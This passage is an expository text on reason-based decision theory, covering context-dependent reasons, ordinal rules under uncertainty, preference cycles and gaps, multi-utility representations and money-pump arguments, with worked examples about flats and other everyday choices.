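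With finitely many reasons, a complete and transitive weighing relation can be represented by a utility function W, which assigns a number to each combination of reasons. The utility of an option is then W of the active reasons that are true of it. The rows of the cake table differ, but they all come from the same four values of W: 3 for both reasons, 2 for health alone, 1 for sweetness alone and 0 for neither.

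The numbers need not come from adding up weights. In the previous section, Luc preferred a pool to a disco, but a disco with a beach to a pool with a beach. Dietrich and List's axioms allow this because the weighing relation ranks whole combinations of reasons. To rule it out, they strengthen the second axiom so that it covers newly active reasons true of both options, not only those true of neither. They point out that without this separability, one cannot say that a reason by itself counts for or against an option, since that can depend on which other reasons are present.

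The theory extends to gambles in the same way. Dietrich and List assume that, for each set of active reasons, the agent maximises the expected value of some utility function. Given weak independence and suitably adapted axioms, these utility functions all come from a single function W. Where the preferences depend on W, it is unique except for the choice of zero and unit. With the numbers for the cakes, a coin flip between the best cake and the worst is worth 1.5 when both reasons are active, so the agent prefers the healthy-only cake, which is worth 2. If only sweetness is active, the agent prefers the flip, which is worth 0.5, to the healthy-only cake, which is worth 0.

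Dietrich and List's theory contains expected utility because they assume it. Their theorem starts from an agent that already maximises expected utility in every state of mind, and adds that the utilities are connected. Ordinary expected utility theory is the special case in which the active reasons never change and are numerous enough to allow any utilities.

### Reasons that depend on the context

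If the available options affect which reasons are active, the agent's choices can form a cycle. Suppose the agent compares any two cars only by the properties that distinguish them. It then chooses the Beetle over the Hybrid for its speed, the Hybrid over the Hummer because it is environmentally friendly, and the Hummer over the Beetle for its size.

That agent has a cyclic weighing relation, but a transitive one would not be enough to prevent the problem. Suppose one flat is quiet, one is sunny and one is central, and each property has a weight of 1. Only quiet is active when the agent compares the quiet flat with the sunny one, only sunlight when it compares the sunny flat with the central one, and only location when it compares the central flat with the quiet one. The agent then prefers the quiet flat to the sunny one, the sunny flat to the central one, and the central flat to the quiet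 one. Whether such an agent is open to exploitation depends partly on whether it foresees the shifts in which properties are active. An agent may foresee them, like the recovering alcoholic Dietrich and List describe, who stays out of a bar because the attractions of wine would become active inside.

One response is to include the context in the description of the options. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Reason-based choice and context-dependence*, distinguish three kinds of property. Option properties, such as being a big fruit, belong to the option in every context. Context properties, such as the basket containing chocolate, belong to the situation. Relational properties, such as being the last apple in the basket, depend on both.

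Their character Pauline thinks it rude to take the last fruit of its kind, and otherwise wants the largest. From a basket with two small apples and a big banana, she takes an apple. If one apple is gone, every choice is rude, so she takes the banana. No ranking of the fruits alone fits both choices, but a ranking by politeness first and size second does, because taking an apple is polite when there are two and rude when there is only one. The same reasons are active in both cases, and one utility function represents Pauline's preferences over fruits described by politeness and size.

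William makes the same choices as Pauline unless there is a chocolate-covered fruit in the basket. The smell of chocolate makes him forget his manners and take the largest fruit. His set of active reasons therefore changes, since politeness is active only without chocolate. But Dietrich and List prove that an agent with fixed active reasons could make all the same choices, by counting the presence of chocolate as one more active property. For example, big, medium and small fruits can get scores of 6, 5 and 4 if taking them is polite and there is no chocolate, and 3, 2 and 1 if taking them is rude or there is chocolate.

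These numbers are partly arbitrary, because William never chooses between a fruit in a basket with chocolate and one in a basket without, so his choices don't show how he would rank the two. For re-description to restore a single ranking, the description has to include every feature of the context that affects which reasons are active, and the agent's preferences among options sharing those features have to be complete and transitive. Since the agent never chooses between options with different context features, their rankings can be placed one above another in any order. The combined ranking then has a utility function if the number of described options is finite.

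The circular car buyer also meets this condition if the description of each option includes which cars are for sale. The Beetle offered alongside the Hybrid is then a different option from the Beetle offered alongside the Hummer, so the preferences no longer form a circle. Taken to the limit, this method works for any behaviour. Dietrich and List point out that if each option is labelled with its whole context, no labelled option occurs in two contexts, so no two choices can conflict. Critics can reasonably ask whether coherence still requires anything, and Dietrich and List themselves regard such maximally specific properties as useless for explaining a choice.

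Dietrich and List prefer to keep William's shifting reasons if these describe his psychology better. They expect a psychologically accurate explanation to give better predictions about new baskets than another explanation that fits the same observed choices.

### Choosing and rejecting

Some of the best-known evidence that active reasons shift comes from experiments on choosing and rejecting. *Reason-based choice* (Shafir, Simonson and Tversky, 1993) describes one in which participants decided a custody case. One parent was average or reasonable in every respect. The other had an above-average income and a very close relationship with the child, but also minor health problems, an extremely active social life and frequent work travel.

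Some participants said which parent should get custody, and 64% of them chose the second parent. Others said which parent should be denied custody, and 55% also chose the second parent. If the wording made no difference, these figures would add up to 100%, because awarding custody to one parent means denying it to the other, but they add up to 119%. If the two groups were alike, then at least 19% of people would have given the second parent custody under one wording and refused it under the other.

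Shafir and colleagues' explanation is that people look for reasons to choose when choosing and reasons to reject when rejecting. Dietrich and List's theory can express this with fixed weights. Suppose the second parent's advantages add up to 5, the disadvantages to −5, and the average parent scores 0. The second parent wins by 5 if the question about awarding custody makes only the advantages active, and loses by 5 if the question about denying it makes only the disadvantages active.

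Later researchers could not reproduce the effect reliably. *Many Labs 2* (Klein et al., 2018), a replication project with thousands of participants in many countries, tested the custody case and found a small effect in the opposite direction, with the two percentages adding up to slightly less than 100%. *Accentuation and compatibility* (Chandrashekar et al., 2021) repeated all eight of Shafir's problems with 1,026 participants. Two problems gave results like the original ones, two gave opposite results and four showed no effect. The average effect was close to zero. These experiments are therefore poor evidence that choosing generally makes pros active and rejecting makes cons active.

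Dietrich and List discuss Tversky and Kahneman's framing experiments, where people's choices between public-health programmes depended on whether the programmes were described in terms of lives saved or lives lost. They also discuss the attraction effect, in which adding an option that is clearly worse than one of the others makes that other option more popular. They can explain this effect in two ways. Either the agent always cares how many of the available options each option beats, or each new option makes a new comparison active. Only the second explanation involves a shift in active reasons, and we cannot tell from the choices alone which explanation is right.

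### What makes a reason active?

In *Dietrich and List on reasons*, Schwarz considers their theory a version of multi-attribute utility theory. Decision analysts have long used multi-attribute utility theory, in which an agent values an option for its combination of attributes, such as a car's price, speed and safety. Dietrich and List add that the attributes can change from one decision to the next. Schwarz does not object to this as a model of preferences, but doubts that it explains what reasons are.

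Suppose somebody prefers coffee to peppermint tea for the taste, and the coffee comes in red cups and the tea in blue ones. Schwarz asks why the colour of the cup could not be the only active property. A weighing relation that puts red above blue would predict the same choice, although colour is not a reason for the person's preference. One could define the active properties as the agent's reasons, but then the theory presupposes reasons and cannot be used to analyse them.

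Dietrich and List suggest several conditions for a reason to be active, without committing to one. They say the agent may only need to distinguish options that have the property from those that lack it, may need to understand vividly what the property involves (as with the horrors of war), or may need to be paying attention to it. None of these conditions explains the cups example, since a person can notice, understand and attend to a colour without caring about it.

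A better reply uses a test that Dietrich and List give in an appendix. A property counts as active in a context if adding it to or removing it from one of two options, with the features of the context held fixed, changes which option the agent chooses. If the person still picks the coffee when it comes in a plain cup, colour isn't active. If the person stops picking the drink in the red cup when it no longer tastes of coffee, taste is active. The test avoids the circularity because it doesn't mention reasons.

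Nobody can run the test if coffee always comes in red cups, so Dietrich and List restrict it to cases where the right comparisons are available. The test also shows which properties are active but not why, so predicting a shift still requires proposing a link between contexts and active reasons. Dietrich and List accept this and argue that even modest proposals are testable. For instance, if at most three properties can be active at once, the agent can sort its options into at most eight classes, because three yes-or-no properties have only eight combinations.

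Schwarz's objection doesn't affect the utility functions, since each set of active properties still has one, whatever makes those properties active. The claim that one weighing relation covers every context is more vulnerable. If the theorist can choose the active reasons after seeing the choices, apparent violations are easy to explain away, as with the Bordeaux.

### Reasons as evidence about value

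Schwarz also argues that the theory leaves out a familiar kind of reason. Rain is a good reason to carry an umbrella, but people who carry one don't usually value the rain. They value being dry, and the rain is a reason because it affects which option will keep them dry. On this view, Dietrich and List model reasons that describe what the agent ultimately cares about, but not reasons that bear on how well an option serves those concerns.

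Itai Sher's *Comparative Value and the Weight of Reasons* (2019) deals with reasons that bear on how well an option does. On Sher's account, the weight of a reason is the difference it makes to expected value. For a choice between options a and b, a simple formula for this idea is

weight of R for a over b = E[V(a) − V(b) given R] − E[V(a) − V(b) given not R],

where V is the value of an option and E is the expected value.

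Suppose staying dry with an umbrella is worth 8, staying dry without one is worth 10, and getting wet is worth 0. Dark clouds appear on 40% of mornings. The chance of rain is 60% with dark clouds and 10% without them, so the overall chance of rain is 30%.

| Information | Take umbrella | Leave it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark clouds | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| No dark clouds | 8 | 9 | −1 |
| None | 8 | 7 | 1 |

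The clouds have a weight of 4 − (−1) = 5 in favour of the umbrella. If we instead compare the clouds with having no information, their weight is 4 − 1 = 3. The two measures never differ on whether something is a reason for or against an option, but they can differ on which of two reasons is weightier, because the second gives a lower weight to a reason that the agent already expected to be true.

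Weights of this kind don't simply add up. Suppose a forecast of rain would also raise the chance of rain from 30% to 60% by itself, and the clouds and the forecast together raise it to 70%. Each has a weight of 3 by itself, but together they move the difference from 1 to 5, a weight of 4 instead of 6, because their evidence largely overlaps. Franklin's columns would count the overlap twice. The agent can avoid this by weighing the forecast in light of the clouds, which gives the forecast a weight of 1. The starting difference of 1, plus 3 for the clouds and 1 for the forecast, then gives the correct total of 5. The total is the same if the agent weighs the forecast first.

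An agent that weighs reasons like this ranks its options by expected utility, because each weight is a change in expected utility. The agent needs V before it can weigh anything, so this account explains reasons in terms of value.

One can recover the differences in the table from the weights, but only by also using the starting difference. Compared with no information, the presence of clouds has a weight of 3 and their absence a weight of −2. Adding the starting difference of 1 to each gives 4 and −1, the differences in the table. If the starting difference were −5, the same weights would give −2 and −7, and the agent would leave the umbrella at home whether or not there were clouds. Someone who wants to build value out of reasons therefore has to start with an overall comparison of the options, which is already a judgement of value.

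With three or more options, a value function also requires the difference between a and c to equal the difference between a and b plus the difference between b and c. An agent that starts from reasons and weighs each pair separately may not meet this requirement. Its reasons might favour a over b by 1, b over c by 1 and c over a by 1, and no values for a, b and c could produce those differences.

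## When do arguments produce cycles or gaps instead of a ranking?

An argument may concern one option, such as that a flat is cheap, or a pair of options, such as that one flat is cheaper than another. If an agent scores each option on one ordered scale, using only the arguments about that option, its preferences are complete and transitive by the lemma about scores. Comparative arguments can produce cycles as well as gaps, because each verdict concerns only two options and the verdicts need not combine into a ranking. Gaps also arise when the agent can neither accept nor reject an argument, or when it has not ranked some values.

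### A cycle from nine true arguments

The flat-hunter in the first section ranked three flats in the order a, b, c on rent; b, c, a on light; and c, a, b on the commute. If the three criteria are equally important, each provides one argument in every comparison. The table shows which flat each argument favours.

| Comparison | Rent | Light | Commute | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a and b | a | b | a | a |
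| b and c | b | b | c | b |
| c and a | a | c | c | c |

All nine arguments are true, and none attacks another, since flat a can be cheaper than b while b is lighter than a. So the cycle in the last column doesn't come from a mistake about the flats.

The cycle arises because the agent uses the facts to compare the flats in pairs. If it used the same facts to score each flat separately, any score that treats the criteria alike would give all three the same number, because each flat is best on one criterion, second on another and worst on the third.

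Possible states of the world can replace the criteria. Suppose the renter's employer will assign them to one of three offices, each equally likely, and the renter cares only about the commute:

| Flat | North office | Central office | South office |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | Short | Medium | Long |
| b | Medium | Long | Short |
| c | Long | Short | Medium |

Flat a has a shorter commute than b to two of the three offices, b has a shorter one than c to two, and c has a shorter one than a to two. A renter who prefers whichever flat is more likely to have the shorter commute therefore again prefers a to b, b to c, and c to a. Under expected utility the flats tie, whatever utility the renter assigns to each commute, because each flat has a one-third chance of each commute.

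### When only the order of outcomes counts

A rule that ignores how much shorter a commute is does without information that can be hard to get. The pessimistic criterion, for instance, needs values and plausibilities on a common scale, and its result can depend on how the agent matches the values to the plausibilities.

Suppose four outcomes have the values 4, 3, 2 and 1. Option A yields the best outcome in a state of plausibility 5 and the worst in a less plausible state. Option B yields the second-best outcome in the first state and the third-best in the second. If the second state has plausibility 1, the pessimist scores A at 4 and B at 3. If it has plausibility 4, A scores 1 and B scores 2, so the preference reverses even though the order of the outcomes and the order of the states are unchanged.

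Fargier and Perny's *Qualitative Models for Decision Under Uncertainty without the Commensurability Assumption* (2013, first presented in 1999) uses a similar example to motivate rules that need only the two orders. Their central axiom, *qualitative independence*, says that the preference between two options depends only on which one has the better outcome in each state, or whether they tie. They also assume that the agent ranks outcomes the same way in every state that matters to it, that it can compare any two outcomes it would get for certain, and that every option is at least as good as itself.

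These assumptions allow only one form of rule. Option a is at least as good as b exactly when the event that a does at least as well as b is at least as likely as the event that b does at least as well as a. One event is at least as likely as another if the agent finds a bet on the first at least as good as a bet on the second for the same prize, so the rule doesn't require probabilities.

The proof replaces the options a and b with two bets. The first pays a prize in every state where a does at least as well as b, and the second pays the same prize in every state where b does at least as well as a. Only the first bet pays where a is better, only the second pays where b is better, and both pay where they tie. The bets therefore compare in every state just as the options do, so by qualitative independence the agent must rank the bets the same way as the options.

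The assumptions include neither completeness nor transitivity. If the agent cannot say which of two events is more likely, the rule produces gaps. If the agent judges likelihood by ordinary probability, the rule is complete but can produce the renter's cycle.

### What transitivity does to the likelihoods

An event is *decisive* if the agent strictly prefers any option that is better in all of the event's states, even when the other option is better in every other state. In the office example, the event that the job is at the north or central office is decisive, so the agent prefers a to b. The event that it is at the north or south office is also decisive, so the agent prefers b to c. If strict preference is transitive, the agent must then prefer a to c. But a has a shorter commute than c only if the job is at the north office, so that event must be decisive on its own.

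With equal chances, the same reasoning makes each of the other two offices decisive alone. That is impossible, because one flat may be better for one office and another flat better for a different office. Chances of 40%, 30% and 30% don't produce a ranking either. Any pair that includes the north office still outweighs the remaining office, by 70% to 30%, so the north office would have to outweigh the other two together, but it has only 40% to their 60%. With chances of 60%, 30% and 10%, it does outweigh them, and the renter ranks the flats a, b, c.

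This argument shows that the overlap of any two decisive events must also be decisive, as long as there are at least three levels of outcome. That conflicts with treating highly probable events as decisive. In a fair lottery with 100 tickets, the event that a given ticket loses has a probability of 99%, so it should be decisive. But some ticket wins, so the overlap of all 100 events contains no states. If that overlap were decisive, as the argument requires, an agent with transitive strict preferences would have to prefer an option that is worse in every state.

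*Qualitative decision theory* (Dubois, Fargier and colleagues, 2002) likewise finds that the ordinal approach is inconsistent with representing uncertainty with probabilities and leads to paradoxes like those of voting. The likelihoods that fit it are those used in default reasoning, where someone who accepts two conclusions as normally true also accepts both together.

With finitely many states, the overlap of all decisive events is the smallest decisive event. Fargier and Perny prove in their first theorem that there is always exactly one such event, and that every state in it has a veto. This means that if a is better than b in one of these states, the agent never strictly prefers b to a. Social choice theorists call the corresponding arrangement among voters an oligarchy.

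Few probability distributions meet this requirement. A state has a veto only if it is at least as probable as all the others together, so either one state has more than half the probability or there are just two possible states with half each. When two options tie in the dominant state, the same condition applies to the remaining states. This condition is stricter than the big-stepped condition from the third section, which three equally probable states satisfy.

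The results so far require only strict preference to be transitive. If the whole relation has to be complete and transitive, no two possible states can be equally likely. With two such states, the options with values (0, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 2) from the third section again produce intransitive ties. Fargier and Perny's second theorem therefore puts all possible states in a strict order of plausibility. The resulting rule is lexicographic, so the preferred option is the one that does better in the most plausible state where the two differ in value.

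On a finite set of options, such a lexicographic rule can be represented by a utility function, and even by an expected utility. For three offices and three levels of commute, probabilities of 9/13, 3/13 and 1/13 with utilities of 2, 1 and 0 reproduce its ranking exactly. Probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% with the same utilities do not. Under these, a flat with a medium commute to the most likely office and a long one to the others has an expected utility of 0.6, while a flat with a long commute to that office and a short one to the others has 0.8, yet the lexicographic renter takes the first flat. An agent that uses only the order of outcomes can therefore have coherent preferences, but only by planning almost entirely around one state.

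An agent that considers all states equally likely cannot meet that condition. If its strict preferences are transitive, it prefers one option to another only when no state favours the second, so most pairs stay undecided. Between these extremes, Dubois, Fargier and Perny show in *Qualitative Decision Theory with preference relations and comparative uncertainty* that if conditions of unanimity and anonymity are added, the agent must measure likelihood by what is called necessity in possibility theory. It then follows the Discri rule with states in place of arguments, preferring one option to another if the most plausible state in which the first does better is more plausible than every state in which it does worse.

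Under that rule, a renter who considers the north office slightly more plausible than the other two will take a flat that is one minute closer to it and an hour farther from both of the others. *Qualitative decision theory* concedes that such rules are sometimes indecisive and sometimes lead to overconfident decisions.

### Three sizes of difference

The theorems above describe what the ordinal rules do when they are transitive. Bouyssou and Pirlot (2005), in *On some ordinal models for decision making under uncertainty*, characterise these rules without assuming transitivity or completeness. They start from a general model that also contains expected utility. In this model, the agent measures how much better one option's outcome is than the other's in each state, and swapping the options reverses the sign of the difference. The agent then combines these differences into an overall verdict.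 Increasing an option's advantage in one state can never turn the verdict against it.

They show that the ordinal rules are exactly those in which the agent recognises at most three sizes of difference: better, equal and worse. Two of their conditions allow differences to be compared across states. Adding the other two implies that any difference larger than its own reverse is at least as large as every other difference so, for example, a minute saved counts as much as an hour saved.

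This explains the cycle better than pairwise comparison does, because expected utility also fits the pairwise model and never produces a cycle. But recognising more sizes of difference is not enough to remove the cycle. Suppose the difference between a short and a medium commute counts as 1, as does the difference between medium and long, and the difference between short and long counts as k. If the offices are equally likely, flat a is ahead of b by 1 twice and behind by k once, for a total of 2 − k. The totals for b over c and c over a are the same.

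With k = 1, as in the ordinal rules, the renter prefers a to b, b to c and c to a. With k = 3, the cycle reverses. Only k = 2 gives a tie. The differences then add up, as they always do when each is one outcome's utility minus another's.

### Ways of avoiding the cycle

An agent may not need transitive preferences. To have a best option in every finite set, it only has to avoid cycles of strict preference. Fargier and Perny considered this weaker requirement and reported that it still gives some state an absolute veto.

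That claim holds only if there are enough levels of outcome. With at least as many levels as states, options can form a cycle in which each beats the next in every state but one, as the three flats do. Preventing such a cycle requires giving some state a veto. With fewer levels, the claim can fail. In one of Bouyssou and Pirlot's examples, there are four equally likely states, and the agent strictly prefers one option to another if it is better in at least two more states than it is worse in. No state has a veto, because an option that is better in the other three is still strictly preferred. Four levels of outcome allow a cycle of four options, but three levels allow no cycles. With three levels, each rise within a state can offset at most two falls over a full cycle, so in each state falls outnumber rises by at most a third of the number of steps. Across the four states, falls therefore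 outnumber rises by at most 4/3 per step on average, but each strict preference requires a difference of at least 2.

According to Fargier and Perny, requiring transitivity only among available options doesn't help much either if those options still cover every combination of three outcomes and three states.

Their preferred solution is to give up qualitative independence and compare options with fixed standards as well as with each other. A renter might ask how likely each flat is to have at most a medium commute. If likelihood is a probability, each flat has a score, and the lemma applies again. But the ranking depends on the chosen standard. If the standard is "at most medium", a flat with a medium commute to every office beats one with a short commute half the time and a long one otherwise, but it loses if the standard is "short".

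The renter can avoid choosing a standard by ranking one flat at least as high as another only when it does at least as well on every standard. The three flats then tie, because each has the same chance of meeting every standard. This relation is transitive, so it removes the cycle, but it leaves a gap between the last two flats because neither does at least as well as the other on every standard.

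### Undecided arguments

Gaps also arise when an agent compares options by their own arguments but can't tell which arguments to accept. Under Dung's account of attack, a cautious agent accepts some arguments, rejects those that an accepted argument attacks, and leaves the rest undecided.

Suppose flat a is near a planned tram line. The city's website supports an argument that the line will open this spring, and a newspaper report supports an argument that it will not. Each argument attacks the other. If the line opens, the strongest argument for flat a has strength 4. If not, the only argument for flat a is its balcony, with strength 2. Flat b has an undisputed argument of strength 3, and flat c has one of strength 1.

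| Flat | Line opens | Line delayed |
|---|---|---|
| a | 4 | 2 |
| b | 3 | 3 |
| c | 1 | 1 |

A bold agent adopts one of the two arguments about the tram and gets a complete ranking, either a, b, c or b, a, c. A cautious agent might accept only what holds in both cases. It then prefers both a and b to c, because c is worse whatever happens to the tram, but it cannot compare a with b.

The gap appears only if the agent treats the argument as undecided. An agent that discards every argument it doesn't accept assigns a strength of 2 to flat a and prefers flat b. Its ranking is complete and transitive, but the agent has treated an open question about the tram as settled in the newspaper's favor.

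### A cycle of attacks is not a cycle of preferences

Attacks are relations between arguments, while preferences are relations between options, so a cycle in one need not produce a cycle in the other. In the example of the three flats, the preferences formed a cycle although no argument attacked another. A cycle of attacks without a cycle of preferences can arise when three letting agents each recommend a different flat. The first has evidence that the second is unreliable, the second has evidence against the third, and the third has evidence against the first.

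These attacks form a cycle, but they don't produce a cycle in the flat-hunter's preferences. Accepting the first recommendation would require a defence against the third agent's attack. Only the second agent's evidence provides one, and the first agent's evidence undermines the second's. The same is true of the other recommendations, so even a bold agent accepts none of them. Depending on how the agent treats undecided arguments, it either ranks the flats equally or leaves them uncompared.

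If four letting agents each dispute the next one's claim in a circle, a bold agent again has a choice between two consistent positions. It can accept the claims of the first and third or those of the second and fourth, since each pair defends itself against the other.

An agent can use attacks to turn a preference cycle into gaps. Suppose the flat-hunter accepts transitivity as a premise. From "a beats b" and "b beats c" they infer "a beats c", which attacks "c beats a". Similar inferences attack the other two verdicts. Any two of the original verdicts, together with what follows from them, now defend themselves against the third. A bold flat-hunter can therefore rank the flats a > b > c, b > c > a or c > a > b. A cautious one accepts none of the verdicts, because no flat beats another in all three rankings.

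### When each ordering of values gives its own verdict

Some disagreements persist even when everyone accepts the same facts, because people rank values differently. The computer scientist Trevor Bench-Capon extended Dung's theory to cover these disagreements. In his value-based argumentation, each argument promotes a value, and an *audience* is an ordering of the values. An attack succeeds for an audience unless that audience ranks the attacked argument's value above the attacking argument's.

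Take a choice between a flat in the centre and one in a suburb, with three arguments:

- The central flat is the one to take, because it saves an hour's travel a day (time).
- The suburban flat is the one to take, because it is cheaper (money).
- Traffic noise in the central flat would ruin the tenant's sleep (health).

The arguments about time and money attack each other, since the tenant can take only one flat, and the argument about health attacks the one about time. The three values have six strict orderings. In the two that put time first, the argument about time resists both attacks and defeats the one about money, so the tenant takes the central flat. If money comes first, the argument about money itself defeats the one about time. If health comes first, the argument about health defeats the one about time, so the argument about money survives even if the audience ranks time above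 money.

Bench-Capon would call the argument about health *objectively acceptable*, because every audience accepts it. The other two are only *subjectively acceptable*, because some audiences accept them and others don't.

Each audience reaches a single verdict here because its ranking of values breaks any cycle of attacks that involves more than one value. At least one argument in such a cycle attacks another whose value the audience ranks higher, and that attack fails. If no cycle consists entirely of arguments with the same value, no successful attacks form a cycle, and Dung's bold and cautious agents accept the same arguments. An ordering of values can therefore settle the letting agents' dispute if their arguments promote different values, but not if all three are only disputing one another's honesty.

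The audience, meaning the ranking of values, is an input to the theory. Someone who hasn't ranked time, money and health, or who thinks several rankings are reasonable, gets several verdicts and no preference that all of them support. New facts can change which arguments survive, but they don't determine how to rank the values.

### A set of utility functions

No single utility function can represent a gap, but a set of them can. A *multi-utility representation* is a set of utility functions such that x is at least as good as y exactly when every function in the set gives x at least as high a value as y. The two columns of numbers for the tram line form such a set. Both place a and b above c, but they rank a and b in opposite orders, so together they represent the cautious agent's preferences, including the gap between a and b.

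Such a set exists whenever the preference relation is transitive and every option is at least as good as itself. Alcantud, Bosi and Zuanon (2015), in *Richter-Peleg multi-utility representations of preorders*, attribute this theorem to Evren and Ok (2011). In *On the multi-utility representation of preference relations*, Evren and Ok call the requirements for multi-utility representations "surprisingly weak" except when the set of functions has to be finite.

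The basic theorem has a short proof. For each option x, define a function that gives 1 to every option at least as good as x and 0 to the rest. If a is at least as good as b, then by transitivity every function that gives 1 to b also gives 1 to a. If a is not at least as good as b, the function for b gives 1 to b and 0 to a. The proof uses one function per option, so a finite set of options needs only finitely many functions.

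For the four flats in the first section, the unanimity rule gave only one strict preference, for a over the slightly worse d. One function for each criterion represents this relation:

| Flat | Rent | Light | Commute |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| b | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| c | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| d | 3 | 1 | 2 |

All three columns rank a above d, and they disagree about every other pair. The column for light and a function that ranks the flats a, d, c, b are enough to represent the same relation, although the second function matches none of the criteria. A multi-utility representation therefore recovers the preferences but not necessarily the considerations behind them.

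The theorem covers Pareto, Impl and BiLexi, the rules for weighing pros and cons that are transitive but incomplete. It doesn't cover BiPoss or Discri, whose indifference is not transitive. A larger set of utility functions can't represent these two rules either, because agreement among utility functions is always transitive.

For lotteries, the corresponding theorem comes from Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok, who published it in 2004. As Danan, Gajdos and Tallon (2014), in *Harsanyi's aggregation theorem with incomplete preferences*, state it, there must be finitely many outcomes, and the agent must satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms without completeness and with a slightly stronger form of continuity. There is then a set of utility functions on outcomes such that one lottery is at least as good as another exactly when its expected utility is at least as high under every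 function. The preferences are complete exactly when one function is enough. (Leonetti (2025) showed that the analogous characterisation fails for uncountably many outcomes.)

Suppose a tenant can keep an acceptable flat or enter a draw that leads to either an excellent flat or a poor one. Set the utility of the excellent flat to 1 and that of the poor one to 0. The tenant's arguments establish only that the utility of the acceptable flat is between 0.3 and 0.6. If the chance of the excellent flat is 20%, keeping the acceptable flat is better under every utility function consistent with those arguments. If it is 70%, the draw is better under every such function. At 50%, the better option depends on which function is used, so the arguments leave a gap in the ranking.

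When the tenant's preferences have gaps, no single expected utility function represents them, even though the tenant satisfies independence and evaluates every lottery by expected utility.

### What one function can still do

An incomplete preference relation can still have a *Richter-Peleg function*, which gives option *a* at least as high a number as option *b* whenever *a* is at least as good as *b*, and a higher number whenever *a* is strictly better. Alcantud and colleagues point out that an agent who maximises such a function can find an option that no available option beats, even though the function doesn't characterise the preferences.

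The tally from the first section, which counts the options that each option is at least as good as, provides one for any finite set of options with transitive preferences. Among the four flats, a gets 2 and each of the others gets 1. These numbers follow the preference for a over d. But they also put a above b and c, although the flat-hunter has no preference between a and either of them. And they give b, c and d the same number, although the flat-hunter isn't indifferent between them. The numbers therefore don't show which of these comparisons the arguments support.

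*Representing preorders with injective monotones* (2021) studies functions that avoid the false ties by giving two options equal numbers only when the agent is indifferent between them. But these functions distort the relation in a different way, by turning every gap into a strict ranking.

A single function in a multi-utility representation can give two options the same value even when one is strictly preferred. In the proof above, the function for b gives 1 to b and 0 to both a and d, so someone maximising it could choose d over a, even though a is strictly preferred. Adding a small multiple of the tally to every function removes this problem. Alcantud and colleagues use the same construction to show that a set of Richter-Peleg functions represents a preference relation whenever a single Richter-Peleg function exists. For lotteries, Gorno's *A strict expected multi-utility theorem* (2017)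 proves that every function in the set can be chosen to follow strict preferences.

A Richter-Peleg function may not exist on an infinite set. Debreu's lexicographic preference, for example, has no utility function, and because it is complete, any Richter-Peleg function for it would be a utility function. The preference still has a multi-utility representation, with infinitely many functions.

A similar tally can be used when indifference is intransitive, as long as strict preference is transitive. It counts only the option itself and those it strictly beats. For the renter who ignores rent differences of less than 50 euros, the flats at 900, 930 and 960 euros get 2, 1 and 1. These numbers correctly put 900 above 960, the renter's only strict preference, but they also put 900 above 930, although the renter is indifferent between those two.

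One function and a threshold are enough to recover this renter's full relation. If each flat's score is minus its rent, the renter strictly prefers one flat to another exactly when the first flat's score is at least 50 higher. But not every quasi-transitive relation can be represented this way, and Discri provides a counterexample.

Suppose the first city has a cathedral, the second has the same cathedral and a park, the third has a museum, and the fourth has the same museum and a pool. The cathedral and the museum are equally strong pros, and the park and the pool are weaker ones. Under Discri, the second city beats the first and the fourth beats the third, because the shared attraction cancels out. Every other pair ties.

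With a threshold t, the second city's number would have to be at least t above the first's, and the fourth's at least t above the third's. The second and fourth numbers would then add up to at least 2t more than the first and third. But the second city ties with the third, and the fourth with the first, so the numbers in each tied pair must differ by less than t. The second and fourth would therefore have to add up to less than 2t more than the first and third, which is a contradiction.

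If an agent's strict preferences contain a cycle, no utility function can represent them, even if it only has to give a higher number to the preferred option in each strict preference. On a finite set of options, cycles are the only obstacle to such a function. Without them, each option's utility can be the number of options it is preferred to, directly or through a chain of strict preferences.

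## Can an agent be exploited when its arguments leave cycles or gaps?

A flat-hunter who goes by the majority of considerations prefers flat a to b, b to c, and c to a. Suppose they lease a and a broker offers them c in exchange for a and a fee of 1 euro. The flat-hunter accepts, then pays another euro to exchange c for b, and a third to exchange b for a. They now have the flat they started with and 3 euros less, and the broker can repeat this series of trades, known as the basic *money pump*.

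The option a−3 is flat a after paying 3 euros. The fees are arguments against the exchanges, but they don't change any verdict, because a few euros don't affect which of two flats is cheaper. However, a and a−3 differ only in money, so the flat-hunter prefers a, and the pump leaves them worse off by their own standards.

### Pumping an agent with foresight

A flat-hunter who knows all three offers in advance can stop this pump by reasoning backwards from the last one. If they held b−2, they would accept a−3, so accepting the second offer would take them from c−1 to a−3. They prefer c−1 to a−3, because c has better light and a better commute, so they plan to refuse the second offer. They still accept the first, because they prefer c−1 to a, and end up paying 1 euro for a flat they like better than the original.

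In *Money Pump with Foresight* (2000), Rabinowicz gave up his earlier view that foresight protects an agent with cyclic preferences. His new pump has three rounds, and the broker repeats any offer that the flat-hunter refuses. In the last round, the flat-hunter accepts any offer, because they prefer the flat offered and no further offers follow. In the second round, accepting therefore takes them one step further round the cycle than refusing, and they always prefer the flat one step further on. The same is true in the first round, where refusing would lead to b−2 and accepting leads to a−3. They therefore accept all three offers, even though they foresee the outcome.

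This reasoning depends on what the flat-hunter would do after refusing an offer that they ought to accept. Someone who has just made such a mistake may no longer trust themselves to choose rationally later. In *A centipede for intransitive preferrers*, Rabinowicz (2001) described another problem in which backward reasoning defeats an agent with cyclic preferences, without the contested assumption that this trust survives a mistake. In *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020) gave a simpler pump that relies less on the agent's trust in their own later rationality.

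Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) sets out a pump of this kind, the Upfront Money Pump. The broker makes up to three offers, and accepting any of them ends the dealings:

1. Pay 1 euro and keep a.
2. Exchange a for b.
3. Exchange a for c.

The flat-hunter could keep a for free by refusing all three offers. But they prefer c to a, so they would accept the third offer. The second offer is therefore a choice between b and c, and they would take b. That makes the first offer a choice between a−1 and b, so they choose a−1 and pay a euro for a flat they already have. If their preferences stay the same after further small payments, a longer sequence of offers can raise the price of keeping a above a million dollars.

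The argument that cyclic preferences are irrational needs five assumptions:

- The agent reasons backwards, at least at the points it can reach without making a mistake.
- What it is rational to choose at any point depends only on what can still happen from there. This is called *separability*.
- If the agent prefers one option to another, it would accept some small loss to get the better one.
- It is irrational to pay knowingly for something one could have kept for free.
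- The series of offers is possible, and preferences that would force an irrational choice in any possible situation are irrational in every situation, however unlikely the offers are.

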